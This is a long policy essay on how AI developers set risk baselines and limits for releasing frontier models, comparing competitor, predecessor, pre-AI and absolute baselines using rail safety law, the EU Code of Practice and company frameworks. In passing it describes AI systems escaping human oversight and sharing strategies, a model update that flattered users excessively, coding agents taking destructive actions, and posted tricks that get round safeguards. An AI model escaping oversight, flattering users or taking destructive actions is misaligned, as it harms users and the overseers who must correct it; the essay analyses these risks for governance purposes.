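The EU's Code of Practice uses this kind of comparison for security. Commitment 6 requires developers to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, and to state which attackers the protection should stop. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, since thieves have little reason to steal a model when a better one is free.

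The exemption covers only security, so the developer must still meet its other duties under the Code, including safeguards against misuse. Williams and colleagues consider it less clear whether the Code would allow a developer to weaken those safeguards because of a competitor. The exemption doesn't depend on whether the open-weight model is safe. The European Commission also doesn't specify how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other at hacking.

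A single release can change this baseline overnight. In an invented example, the best open-weight model scores 30% on a hacking test and a closed model scores 60%. Another company then publishes the parameters of a new model that scores 80%, so the closed model goes from 30 points above the best open-weight model to 20 points below it.

The closed model falls from well above the baseline to well below it from one day to the next, although nothing about it has changed. If its other capabilities are also inferior to the new model's, its developer can stop applying the Code's security measures to it. The change is permanent, because the other company can't take back the published parameters.

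The baseline also depends on how cautious the company that published the open-weight model was. Suppose the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, and the model would otherwise have scored 90% on a hacking test. A closed model that scores 85% is better at hacking than the open-weight model, but it would have been worse if the company had left the material in. Under a competitor baseline, one company's decision about its training data can therefore determine which precautions other companies may drop.

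### What a company would have to show

Williams and colleagues argue that a company must establish three things before it can claim that weaker safeguards would leave total risk about the same:

- Capability: the competitor's model really has passed the dangerous threshold.
- Safeguards: the competitor's safeguards really are weaker.
- Total risk: lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the risk from all models together.

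Companies find even their own models hard to assess, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a competitor's model, they may have to rely on published results that come from different tests or overstate the model's performance. Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, because developers keep some of them secret and different techniques can be equally effective. Commercial pressure may also lead a company to underestimate its competitor's safeguards. GovAI found that the frameworks do not explain how companies would deal with any of these problems.

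Companies can check the first two points more easily for an open-weight model, because they can download it, test it and see how easily its safeguards can be removed. A closed competitor might strengthen its safeguards a week later, and a company that had lowered its own would lose its justification for doing so. The competitor baseline is probably most defensible for open-weight models, which stay available whatever their developers do.

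Whether total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, GovAI says three conditions must hold for it to stay the same. Attackers must know that the riskier model exists, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no additional advantage from using the two models together. GovAI considers the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

In the example of the 100 would-be attackers, the first two conditions determine *s*. A novice may know only the most famous chatbot, and may lack the hardware or skill to run an open-weight model. If only 30% switch, the careful developer's safeguards still prevent 63 of the 90 attacks. The third condition matters because an attacker might use one model to plan an attack and another to write the code. Weakening the second model's safeguards could then allow an attack that neither model could support alone.

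Accidents are less likely to meet the test, because they increase with the number of people exposed. GovAI gives the examples of models that worsen users' mental health, assist suicide attempts or give bad medical advice. If a competitor's chatbot gives dangerous advice to a million people, a second company that relaxes its own chatbot to the same standard exposes its users too. If the developer of the new coding agent let its rate rise from 4 to the competitor's 8 per 10,000 tasks, the agent would take 800 destructive actions per million tasks instead of 400. That could reduce total harm only if the stricter version would drive many customers away, as in the example of the permission requests. The developer would need evidence that customers were leaving, not just that a worse competitor existed.

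For loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight, there is even less reason to expect a second dangerous model to leave total risk unchanged. A second model may partly replace the first for an attacker choosing between them, but one model's escape doesn't stop another from escaping. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could double the probability. Several escaped models might also amplify each other's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies.

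Williams and colleagues mention GAMAB as evidence that other industries use marginal risk, but they find it unusual to measure that risk against competitors. They can hardly imagine an aviation regulator letting an airline or manufacturer lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. GAMAB would not support that argument, because it treats the existing rail system as a minimum on the grounds that experience and current practice support its safety. But under these clauses, a competitor's AI model becomes the baseline because its safeguards are inadequate.

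They also warn that such comparisons can erode standards over time, even if every company measures the risk correctly.

### When one more developer adds little risk

Some critics reject any use of marginal risk for judging catastrophic risks. There are between three and ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so dividing the total risk equally would make each responsible for a tenth to a third of it. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

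That division assumes that the risks add up, and for very large risks they don't. Suppose each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each system has a 10% chance of being safe, and the first one built decides the outcome, because a safe one would prevent dangerous ones from arising later. With *n* developers, the probability of catastrophe is

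0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 percentage points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 |

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to a risk of 86.4%, far less than a third of the total. The calculation is correct, and it shows that one developer's added risk can be small because the existing risk is already so high. If each developer had a 1% chance of building the system instead of 80%, two of them would create a risk of about 1.8%, and a third would add 0.9 points, increasing the total by half. The argument that one more developer hardly matters is therefore weakest when the risk is still low enough to be worth keeping low.

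Which developer counts as the third is also arbitrary. Each of the three can truthfully claim that the risk would fall by only 2.88 points if it alone stopped. Those three contributions add up to 8.64 points, yet the risk would fall by 89.28 points if all three stopped. When each company takes the others' behaviour as given, nearly all the risk is attributed to no one. An agreement to stop together would remove that risk, but a comparison that treats competitors as fixed can't show the agreement's value.

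The calculation also assumes that a third developer doesn't change how the first two behave. If the extra competition made everyone hurry, so that each system's chance of being safe fell from 10% to 5%, the risk with three developers would be 94.2%, and the third developer would have added 7.8 percentage points.

On the other hand, the newcomer might be more careful than the others. Suppose its system has a 50% chance of being safe, and all three companies are equally likely to be first. The risk then falls from 86.4% to 76.1%. The third developer's entry reduces the risk as long as its own chance of safety is above about 19% and the others don't speed up or become less careful in response. This is close to Anthropic's reason for building frontier models. But the argument supports joining the race only with better safeguards than the others have, so it no longer applies to a company that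 lowers its safeguards to its competitors' level.

Courts have had to deal with harms that several parties cause together. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Some jurisdictions would hold every mine's operator liable, even though each could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference because the other four mines would still have made the worker ill. An AI company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it because a competitor has none could be in an even worse legal position, because it has already shown that it knew of the danger.

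## The case for a fixed limit

A company that measures its model against competitors' models can end up accepting whatever risk the least careful competitor accepts. A fixed limit avoids this because new releases don't change it. Some supporters still compare the new model with a baseline, but they set that baseline at a fixed date, usually before AI models became very capable. Others want a cap on absolute risk, or on dangerous capabilities, regardless of what else is on the market.

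### Baselines from before modern AI

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a "pre-AI" baseline as a world without modern AI systems and a "post-AI" baseline as a world that includes the most dangerous models already available.

Suppose novices who try to make a known biological weapon succeed 1% of the time with ordinary tools, 3% with the best model on the market and 3.5% with a new model. If a release may add at most one percentage point, the new model passes against the post-AI baseline of 3%, because it adds half a point, but fails against the pre-AI baseline of 1%, because it adds 2.5 points. The model already on the market also fails against the pre-AI baseline, because it adds two points.

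Alaga and Chen worry that if developers shift to post-AI baselines, each model may seem safe compared with the last one while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep".

The Frontier Model Forum also sees problems with what it calls static historical standards, thresholds that developers set once, for example in 2023, and never adjust. These are clear and consistent, but they could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards, and companies may be unable to keep to them without industry-wide or international standards. The Forum leaves the question open. One possible approach it mentions is that developers promise to be at least as strict as the industry currently is, and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. That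 would still be a rolling baseline, so the standard would fall if the whole industry became laxer.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about what affects the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last is the hardest, because a pre-AI baseline can show that the total risk is too high but not which company should reduce it.

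### The dates in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows why readers need to know the baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, it uses a 2021 baseline that assumes "unlimited access" to that year's tools. This baseline is pre-AI because ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

For models that speed up AI research, OpenAI uses 2024 as the baseline instead. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the Critical threshold is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. AI researchers were already using AI models in 2024, so this baseline is fixed but not pre-AI. The framework's clause on competitors adds a post-AI baseline for safeguards.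 OpenAI may have good reasons for using different baselines for different purposes, but readers can't tell from a phrase like "marginal risk" which one applies.

The 2021 baseline still seems to stand. OpenAI repeated it in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties. In August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But it applied the existing thresholds to its Astra model in September, and no replacement framework appears to have come out by early December.

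The May document also has a lower tier for models that offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". OpenAI gives no date for that comparison, so the baseline will move towards a post-AI one as websites and search engines carry more AI-written text, even if the document's wording stays the same.

### When the date grows old

A 2021 baseline becomes harder to use every year. To measure it directly, researchers would need volunteers to work without AI, but the internet now contains a lot of AI output. They could give the volunteers archived websites and old software, though people who have used chatbots for years may have learned things from them that a novice in 2021 wouldn't have known.

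The Frontier Model Forum objects that a static standard ignores changes in threats, some of which have nothing to do with AI. In the example of the novice, suppose that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers better than they did in 2021, so the chance of success with ordinary tools falls from 1% to 0.4%. A new model then raises it to 1.2%. Compared with 2021, the risk has risen by only 0.2 points, even though the model tripled it and cancelled the benefit of better screening.

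The error can also overstate the risk a model adds. If cheaper laboratory equipment raised the chance to 2% without any help from AI, a model that raised it further to 2.3% would seem to have added 1.3 percentage points when it had added only 0.3.

A better baseline may be today's world without frontier AI. This keeps AI out of the comparison but lets everything else change. OpenAI already uses similar wording for choosing which risks to track. It considers what people can do with existing tools "but without access to frontier AI", and gives 2021 only as an example. However, people increasingly use AI to build the other tools, which complicates this baseline. A DNA screening system written by an AI model, for example, would exist in today's world but perhaps not in one without frontier AI.

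### How much risk is too much

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose a more direct limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries have such limits, including the MEM rule and the design targets in European rail. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the ALARP principle described earlier applies.

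A limit of this kind has several advantages over a list of dangerous capabilities. It uses the same unit for every danger, so a developer can see whether it is spending too much on protection against cyberattacks and too little on protection against biological weapons. If the developer or a regulator sets the limit before the tests, the developer can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The limit also lets the developer choose the cheapest safeguards that work.

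Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase in risk rather than the total. They want that limit set in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year and sharks kill four, the first rise means 5,000 more deaths a year and the second means one more every five years. A rule that allowed every model to add 5% would therefore permit much more fraud, which is common, while prohibiting a trivial increase in a rare harm. If AI creates a new danger, such as a model escaping human control, there is no existing risk to take a percentage of, and the increase is the same as the total.

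Somebody still has to choose the limit. Regulators have looked at the risks people accept when they drive, copied limits from other industries, or weighed costs against benefits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the maximum yearly probability allowed ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries, a factor of 100,000.

Part of the variation comes from how much worse regulators consider a large accident. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × *N* people is

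10⁻⁵ / *N*² per year

The rule allows a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. At these limits, the expected number of deaths a year is 10⁻⁴ for the smaller accident and 10⁻⁶ for the larger, so the rule treats each death in the larger accident as a hundred times as serious.

Weighing benefits is even harder for AI than for most technologies. Maritime regulators used aviation to estimate how much benefit society requires for each expected death, and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may not reflect many of AI's benefits, such as scientific discoveries. But they argue that companies already weigh benefits against harm implicitly whenever they release a model. They would rather regulators did this, because the harm would fall largely on people outside the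 company.

### What the limit covers

A numerical limit also means little until someone decides which harms it covers. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic gases and blast in a rocket launch. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, roughly the sum of the old limits. A developer that split "misuse" into ten smaller risks and applied the original limit to each could accept ten times as much total risk.

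The period over which harm is counted also matters. A limit on the harm a model causes within 12 months would fit a company's business year, but it would miss harm from a terrorist group that needed three years to make a weapon.

A fixed limit on each model does not limit the total risk from all models. Suppose each model is allowed a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. If the chances are independent, ten such models carry a combined chance of about 1 in 10,000, and a hundred about 1 in 1,000. A regulator that wants to limit the total would have to divide it among developers and allow for newcomers. *CENTRY* (2026) uses a similar "risk budget" within a single AI system, setting an acceptable limit for each component. It also proposes to keep re-estimating the risk after release, since new data or new uses can change it even if the model stays the same.

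### Estimating the risk

A developer needs an estimate of risk to apply a limit on it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out one way to make that estimate. Analysts first describe a scenario as a series of quantities, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success at each stage. They estimate each quantity for a world in which nobody uses large language models, using historical rates, incident reports and case studies. At least one expert in the field reviews every scenario. The analysts then estimate how much risk large language models add.

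An invented cyberattack shows how the calculation works:

| Quantity | Without AI models | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try in a year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of a workable plan | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of getting into the target's network | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of then causing serious damage | 10% | 10% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Expected damage per year, at $200 million per attack | $24 million | $60 million |

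By the analysts' estimates, the model adds $36 million of expected damage a year. The figure would be $288 million if all three probabilities were twice as high as estimated, both with and without the model, and $4.5 million if they were all half as high. In all three cases, the risk with the model is 2.5 times the risk without it, because the errors cancel in the ratio. They can cancel in the same way when a model is compared with its predecessor.

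The main difficulty for a fixed limit is that nobody knows the absolute increase in risk at all precisely. Regulators need that figure to judge whether the harm is large or small, and they can't work it out from the ratio between two risks alone, though the ratio is fairly easy to estimate. Koessler and colleagues call the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of their proposal. There is little data from past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack.

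The uncertainty matters most when the limit falls inside the range of plausible estimates. In the example, the model would pass a limit of $1 billion and fail a limit of $1 million whichever estimate is right. At $50 million, the regulator can't tell whether the model passes, and could ask for better evidence or stronger safeguards before release. Comparing the model with an older one doesn't avoid this uncertainty, because judging whether the older model's risk was acceptable also requires at least a rough estimate of that risk.

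Companies that want to release a model also have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people about different stages of an attack, so that no assessor can aim for a convenient total. For a biological weapon, one might estimate the chance of acquiring the pathogen and another the chance of releasing it. Developers could also check whether their assessors are paying attention. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* tried this with a cybersecurity expert who had to estimate twelve probabilities. The researchers had falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons given for them.

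For now, Koessler and colleagues don't want an estimate to decide a release by itself. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests.

### From risk to capability

In practice, they recommend that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds, because tests measure what a model can do much more reliably than anyone can estimate the resulting harm. The limit on risk would help set those thresholds. In the cyberattack example, if a model may add at most $20 million a year, the developer would work out how good at hacking a model must be to add that much, and test for that level of skill.

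Few companies seem to have defined how much risk they will tolerate. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) notes that AI companies' policies include neither a well-defined level of tolerable risk nor any quantitative assessment. At the end of the same year, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* still found the definition of acceptable risk underdeveloped across the industry. Google DeepMind's score on this point fell after its September 2025 revision, under which the company assesses risk "holistically" without specifying a method. Without a stated limit, a company might set its cyber threshold where the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 and its biological threshold where it is 1 in a million without anyone noticing the difference.

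Measure 4.1 of the EU's Code of Practice also relies on capabilities. For the main risks, developers must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may add estimates of risk. They must explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests fail to bring out its full abilities, or users get round the safeguards. The Code requires every developer to have a limit but gives no figure for acceptable risk, so each developer chooses its own limit.

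To leave a margin for error, OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if the company can't rule that out. It applied this approach to Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on August 7, 2026. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help. This definition doesn't compare the model with humans or earlier models, but what it covers could change, since a system that counts as well defended today may not in five years.

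The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls and continued the rest. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring took about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitored. By September 1, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards for release.

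The threshold clearly had an effect, because it triggered safeguards that took substantial resources, but it did not rule out a release. OpenAI had to judge separately whether those safeguards reduced the risk enough, and it has no numerical limit for that judgement.

OpenAI has since suggested a different kind of cap. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each step up. A limit relative to people is fixed only if people's abilities stay the same. If it counts what people can do with AI tools, it will rise as those tools improve.

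### What American state laws require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risks, which it defines by severity: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a much higher bar of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for the disasters it covers, and leaves developers to set their own thresholds.

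SB 53 does include a comparison, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot. This effectively compares the model with what people could find before AI, but the baseline has no fixed date, so it may weaken over time. If somebody used a chatbot to write a manual on making a toxin and posted it online, a developer could presumably argue that the information was now available from a website.

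New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and adds annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to require them. An auditor can check whether a company has kept to its own limit, which makes the limit harder to ignore. But none of the three laws appears to set a maximum probability of catastrophe or require that a new model be no riskier than an older one.

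### When only one developer stops

A developer that keeps to a fixed limit may achieve little if other developers exceed it, which is largely why Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment. That decision supports the Frontier Model Forum's doubt that companies can sustain a static standard alone.

The objection is much weaker against a limit that binds every developer in a market. But even a national law can't fully prevent misuse, since an attacker may be able to download a model from a country without such a law.

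If companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, their expectations can also become self-fulfilling. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company may act recklessly because it expects the others to. Suppose two companies could each release a model that raises the novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%. Each expects the other to go ahead, concludes that its own model would add nothing, and releases it. If both had used a pre-AI baseline and allowed an increase of at most one percentage point, neither would have released its model, and the chance would have stayed at 1%.

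Once one company has gone ahead, the other faces a dilemma that a pre-AI baseline doesn't resolve. The second company could at least publish both comparisons. In the earlier example, the developer would report that its model raises the risk by half a percentage point over the best model available and by 2.5 points over ordinary tools. A regulator might allow the release because of the first figure, while the second would show how much risk the whole industry had added.

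## Whether any baseline meets rail's conditions for a reference system

A comparison can show that a new system is acceptable only if the existing system is similar enough. AI developers don't have to meet the four conditions that European rail law sets for a reference system, but the conditions are a useful check on how much a comparison can support. For a new flagship model, no baseline clearly meets all four:

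| Condition | Predecessor | Human worker | Competitor's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven in use, still approvable | Partly: heavy use, but only for months | Mostly: a long record, often poorly measured | Weakly: a short record that outsiders can't see |
| Similar functions and interfaces | For small updates | For single tasks | Often, but hard to verify |
| Similar operating conditions | If access and supervision stay the same | Rarely | Sometimes |
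| Similar environment | At first | Partly | Mostly |

A fixed date such as 2021 isn't in the table because it refers to the state of the world at that time, not to a system that people have used.

### Proven in use and still approvable

Railway signalling can run for decades, but a leading AI model lasts a year or two. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's list of retirements show how long other companies could build products on each model, counted from the date in its version name:

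| Model | Version date | Withdrawal date | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |

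None of them reaches the two years of service expected of a reference system in the French guide. Consumers lose access to models even sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, after six months, and GPT-5.1 in March, after four (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026).

A developer has to make the comparison before the successor comes out, when the record is even shorter. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, so the first two had each been in use for about two months when the next one came out. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 counted 14 flagship models released by Anthropic and OpenAI together in the first 265 days of the year, or one every 19 days (*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, 2026).

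Users also switch to new models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models have a half-life of six weeks, based on data from the cloud company Vercel. If that means a model's use halves every six weeks after its peak, all its later use adds up to about 8.7 weeks (6/ln 2) at the peak rate, however long the model stays on sale. Vercel's customers build software, and other users may well switch more slowly.

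A short record can still be a large one. If a model completed 300 million tasks in two months without destroying anyone's data, its true rate would very probably be below one in 100 million. But this works only for harm that people notice quickly. Suppose a coding agent sometimes leaves a security hole in a program, and people take *D* days on average to find it. If the agent works at a steady rate, and each hole is equally likely to come to light on any day, the share that people have found after *T* days is

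1 − (*D*/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*D*))

If the delay averages 90 days, people have found 27% of the holes after 60 days and 88% after two years. A developer that launches a successor after 60 days therefore knows of roughly a quarter of this harm.

Some faults have been found only after release. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users excessively, which the company's tests had missed. Other problems take months to establish. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had released two more Opus models. There appears to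 be no systematic count of faults found after release, so it is hard to say how typical these cases are.

The other half of the condition is that the reference would still qualify for approval today. This has no direct equivalent where nobody licenses models. The nearest test is whether the developer would release the old model under its current rules. A competitor's model is a riskier choice, because other developers can't see its incident logs and it may be withdrawn without warning. A company that had chosen Fable 5 as its reference in June would have lost access to it within days of the launch.

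Human workers do best on this condition. Doctors and drivers are licensed, and people have done these jobs for generations. Rail law doesn't rule them out as a reference. The European Commission excludes human operators from its definition of a "technical system", but a "system" can be any part of the railway that undergoes a change. The proposer must describe any relevant human elements of that system. The reference for a driverless train could therefore be the driver together with the automatic brake and the operating rules.

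### Similar functions and interfaces

Developers usually can't find a reference model that has a long record and also resembles the model they want to release, because the longer a model has been in use, the less it resembles new ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have been available for 29 months when OpenAI withdraws it in January 2027, long enough to satisfy the French guide. But OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, is from two generations later.

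Frequent releases should make each step smaller, unless progress also speeds up. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, two months between releases would bring about as much progress as four months did before.

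That estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, so two months could correspond to 2.2 to 5.8 months of earlier progress. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

When judging whether a model is similar to its predecessor, a sudden jump matters more than the average pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress except for one step change at Mythos. A predecessor might therefore be a fair reference for most releases but not for one that makes such a jump, which is the release that matters most.

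Individual abilities can change much faster than the average. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects. The other models listed score at most 21.3%, and they include Fable 5.1, which came out only in September. Dangerous abilities can also spread within a product line. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as the first Opus model to launch with cybersecurity and biology safeguards similar to those of Fable 5.1. Opus 5 is therefore a doubtful reference for those two risks, even though it is the immediate predecessor. Fable 5.1 is a closer match, but it had been available for only three weeks.

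A developer may not be able to tell whether two models are similar. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Interfaces also change between model releases. Anthropic's release notes from the summer of 2026 describe a memory feature that lets Claude draw on earlier conversations. By default, it is on for individual subscribers and off for organisations. The same model is therefore part of two different systems, and only the one with memory can reveal what a user said in an earlier conversation.

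Human workers have similar functions to an AI model only in a defined job, such as renewing prescriptions. A competitor's flagship model usually does much the same things as the developer's own, so it may be the closest match on this condition. But the developer would have to establish that without inside access to the competitor's model, and sometimes with no time to compare the two. For example, OpenAI released two GPT-6 models on the same day that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*).

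### Similar operating conditions and environment

Even a small improvement can change how people use a model. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) describes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from November 2025, as incremental improvements. Yet with them, coding agents went from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily work. A programmer who used to check every line may now let the agent work alone for an hour. If the new agent makes half as many mistakes but the programmer catches only 40% of them instead of 90%, the number of mistakes that get through triples. The predecessor's record comes from a time when people checked its work more closely.

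Operating conditions differ most between a model and a human worker. An engineer works on one problem at a time, goes home in the evening and asks a colleague before doing something drastic. A company can run 50 copies of an agent through the night with the same password. The company could bring these conditions closer by limiting the agent to one task at a time and requiring a colleague's approval, but it would lose much of the agent's benefit.

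The requirement for a similar environment is harder to meet because a frontier model has no fixed purpose, whereas a train carries people or goods along a track. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same contrast with nuclear power, which has a clearly defined use, and adds that AI developers have to pay more attention to deliberate misuse than the aviation industry does. The environmental factors that the European Commission lists for railways include heat, shocks, vibration and electromagnetic interference. Engineers can measure all of these, but people who want to misuse a model can study it to find ways to make it fail.

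Some users look for ways around a model's safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask a model for help with fraud, and ten succeed. Then somebody posts a trick online that gets round the safeguards, and 300 succeed the next day. The model hasn't changed, but its risk has risen thirtyfold. A good record from before the trick is weak evidence about the model's safety now, and even weaker evidence about a successor's.

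Under rail law, an unchanged system can need a new assessment. When one country has accepted a system, an assessor in another country is required to recognise that assessment only if the system will operate under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions. An AI model released in a new country might be used in a language in which its safeguards are weaker. Even in the same country, conditions may have changed since last year.

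A competitor's model on sale at the same time faces many of the same attackers, so its environment is the closest match. But attackers may have spent a year attacking the competitor's model and only a day on the new one, and a trick that fails against one may work against the other.

### A small update to a customer-service model

The conditions are easier to meet when a company uses a model for one job. For example, a shop might have an AI assistant that answers questions about deliveries and can give refunds of up to $50. The assistant has handled six million conversations in 14 months, and the shop wants to install an update that shortens its replies and improves its Polish.

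The old version is a reasonable reference. Its record covers a busy Christmas season, and the shop would still approve it today. The updated version has the same tools and refund limit, and staff still take over difficult conversations. It also serves the same customers, including the dishonest ones.

Under point 2.2.6 of the rail regulation, a proposer with a suitable reference may limit its search for hazards to checking that the reference is relevant and finding the deviations from it. For the shop, the deviations are the shorter replies, which might leave out a safety warning, and the Polish conversations. The shop could do much of this checking by running representative requests through both models and comparing the answers before switching, as OpenAI advises customers who change models.

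GPT-4o's flattery shows that a small update can still introduce a fault that nobody was looking for. The shop should therefore use the new version in a small share of its conversations first and keep the old one ready.

The provider may force a bigger change. If the assistant runs on GPT-4o, the shop has to replace the model by January 14, 2027, and the recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, is far more than a small update. It may give different kinds of wrong answers, which the old record covers less well. But it can still only look up orders and give refunds of up to $50, so many of the possible harms stay the same however clever the model is. The shop can therefore rely on the comparison more for refunds than for advice about a faulty product, where the harm depends on what the model writes.

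### A model that can find serious software flaws

Suppose a developer's new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks, though its predecessor could not. Anthropic faced roughly this situation in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, and warned that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage.

The predecessor can't serve as the reference for this hazard because it lacks the function. Human security experts have it, but they are few and work slowly, whereas the model would offer the skill to every customer at any hour. A competitor's model might have the same ability, but if it has been available for only a few weeks, or only to approved partners, it has no record of safe use by the general public.

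Where no reference system covers a hazard, rail law requires a code of practice or, failing that, an explicit risk estimate under point 2.5.1. A code that the railway sector doesn't widely recognise must satisfy the independent assessor. By analogy, an AI developer couldn't rely on its own safety framework unless it satisfied an independent assessor. The risk estimate may be qualitative, so a developer without reliable numbers would still have to produce one.

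Anthropic responded by having an older model, Opus 4.8, answer queries on some topics in place of Fable 5. In rail terms, this safeguard is meant to bring the new hazard back within the limits of an existing system. It works only for queries that the filter recognises. If 1,000 people each send a request for attack code and the filter diverts 98% of the requests, 20 still reach the more capable model, and the comparison with Opus 4.8 doesn't cover those. Opus 4.8 had also been on sale for less than two weeks, so it was hardly proven in use.

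### Analysing only the new hazards

The strongest reply from supporters of comparison is that one new hazard doesn't make the whole comparison worthless. The model that can find software flaws may also give medical advice, write contracts and answer tax questions, much as its predecessor did. The developer could compare the two models on the hazards of those shared uses and save the full analysis for the new hazard. European rail law allows this, because the proposer may use a different principle for each hazard. This approach would let safety teams concentrate on the dangers they understand least.

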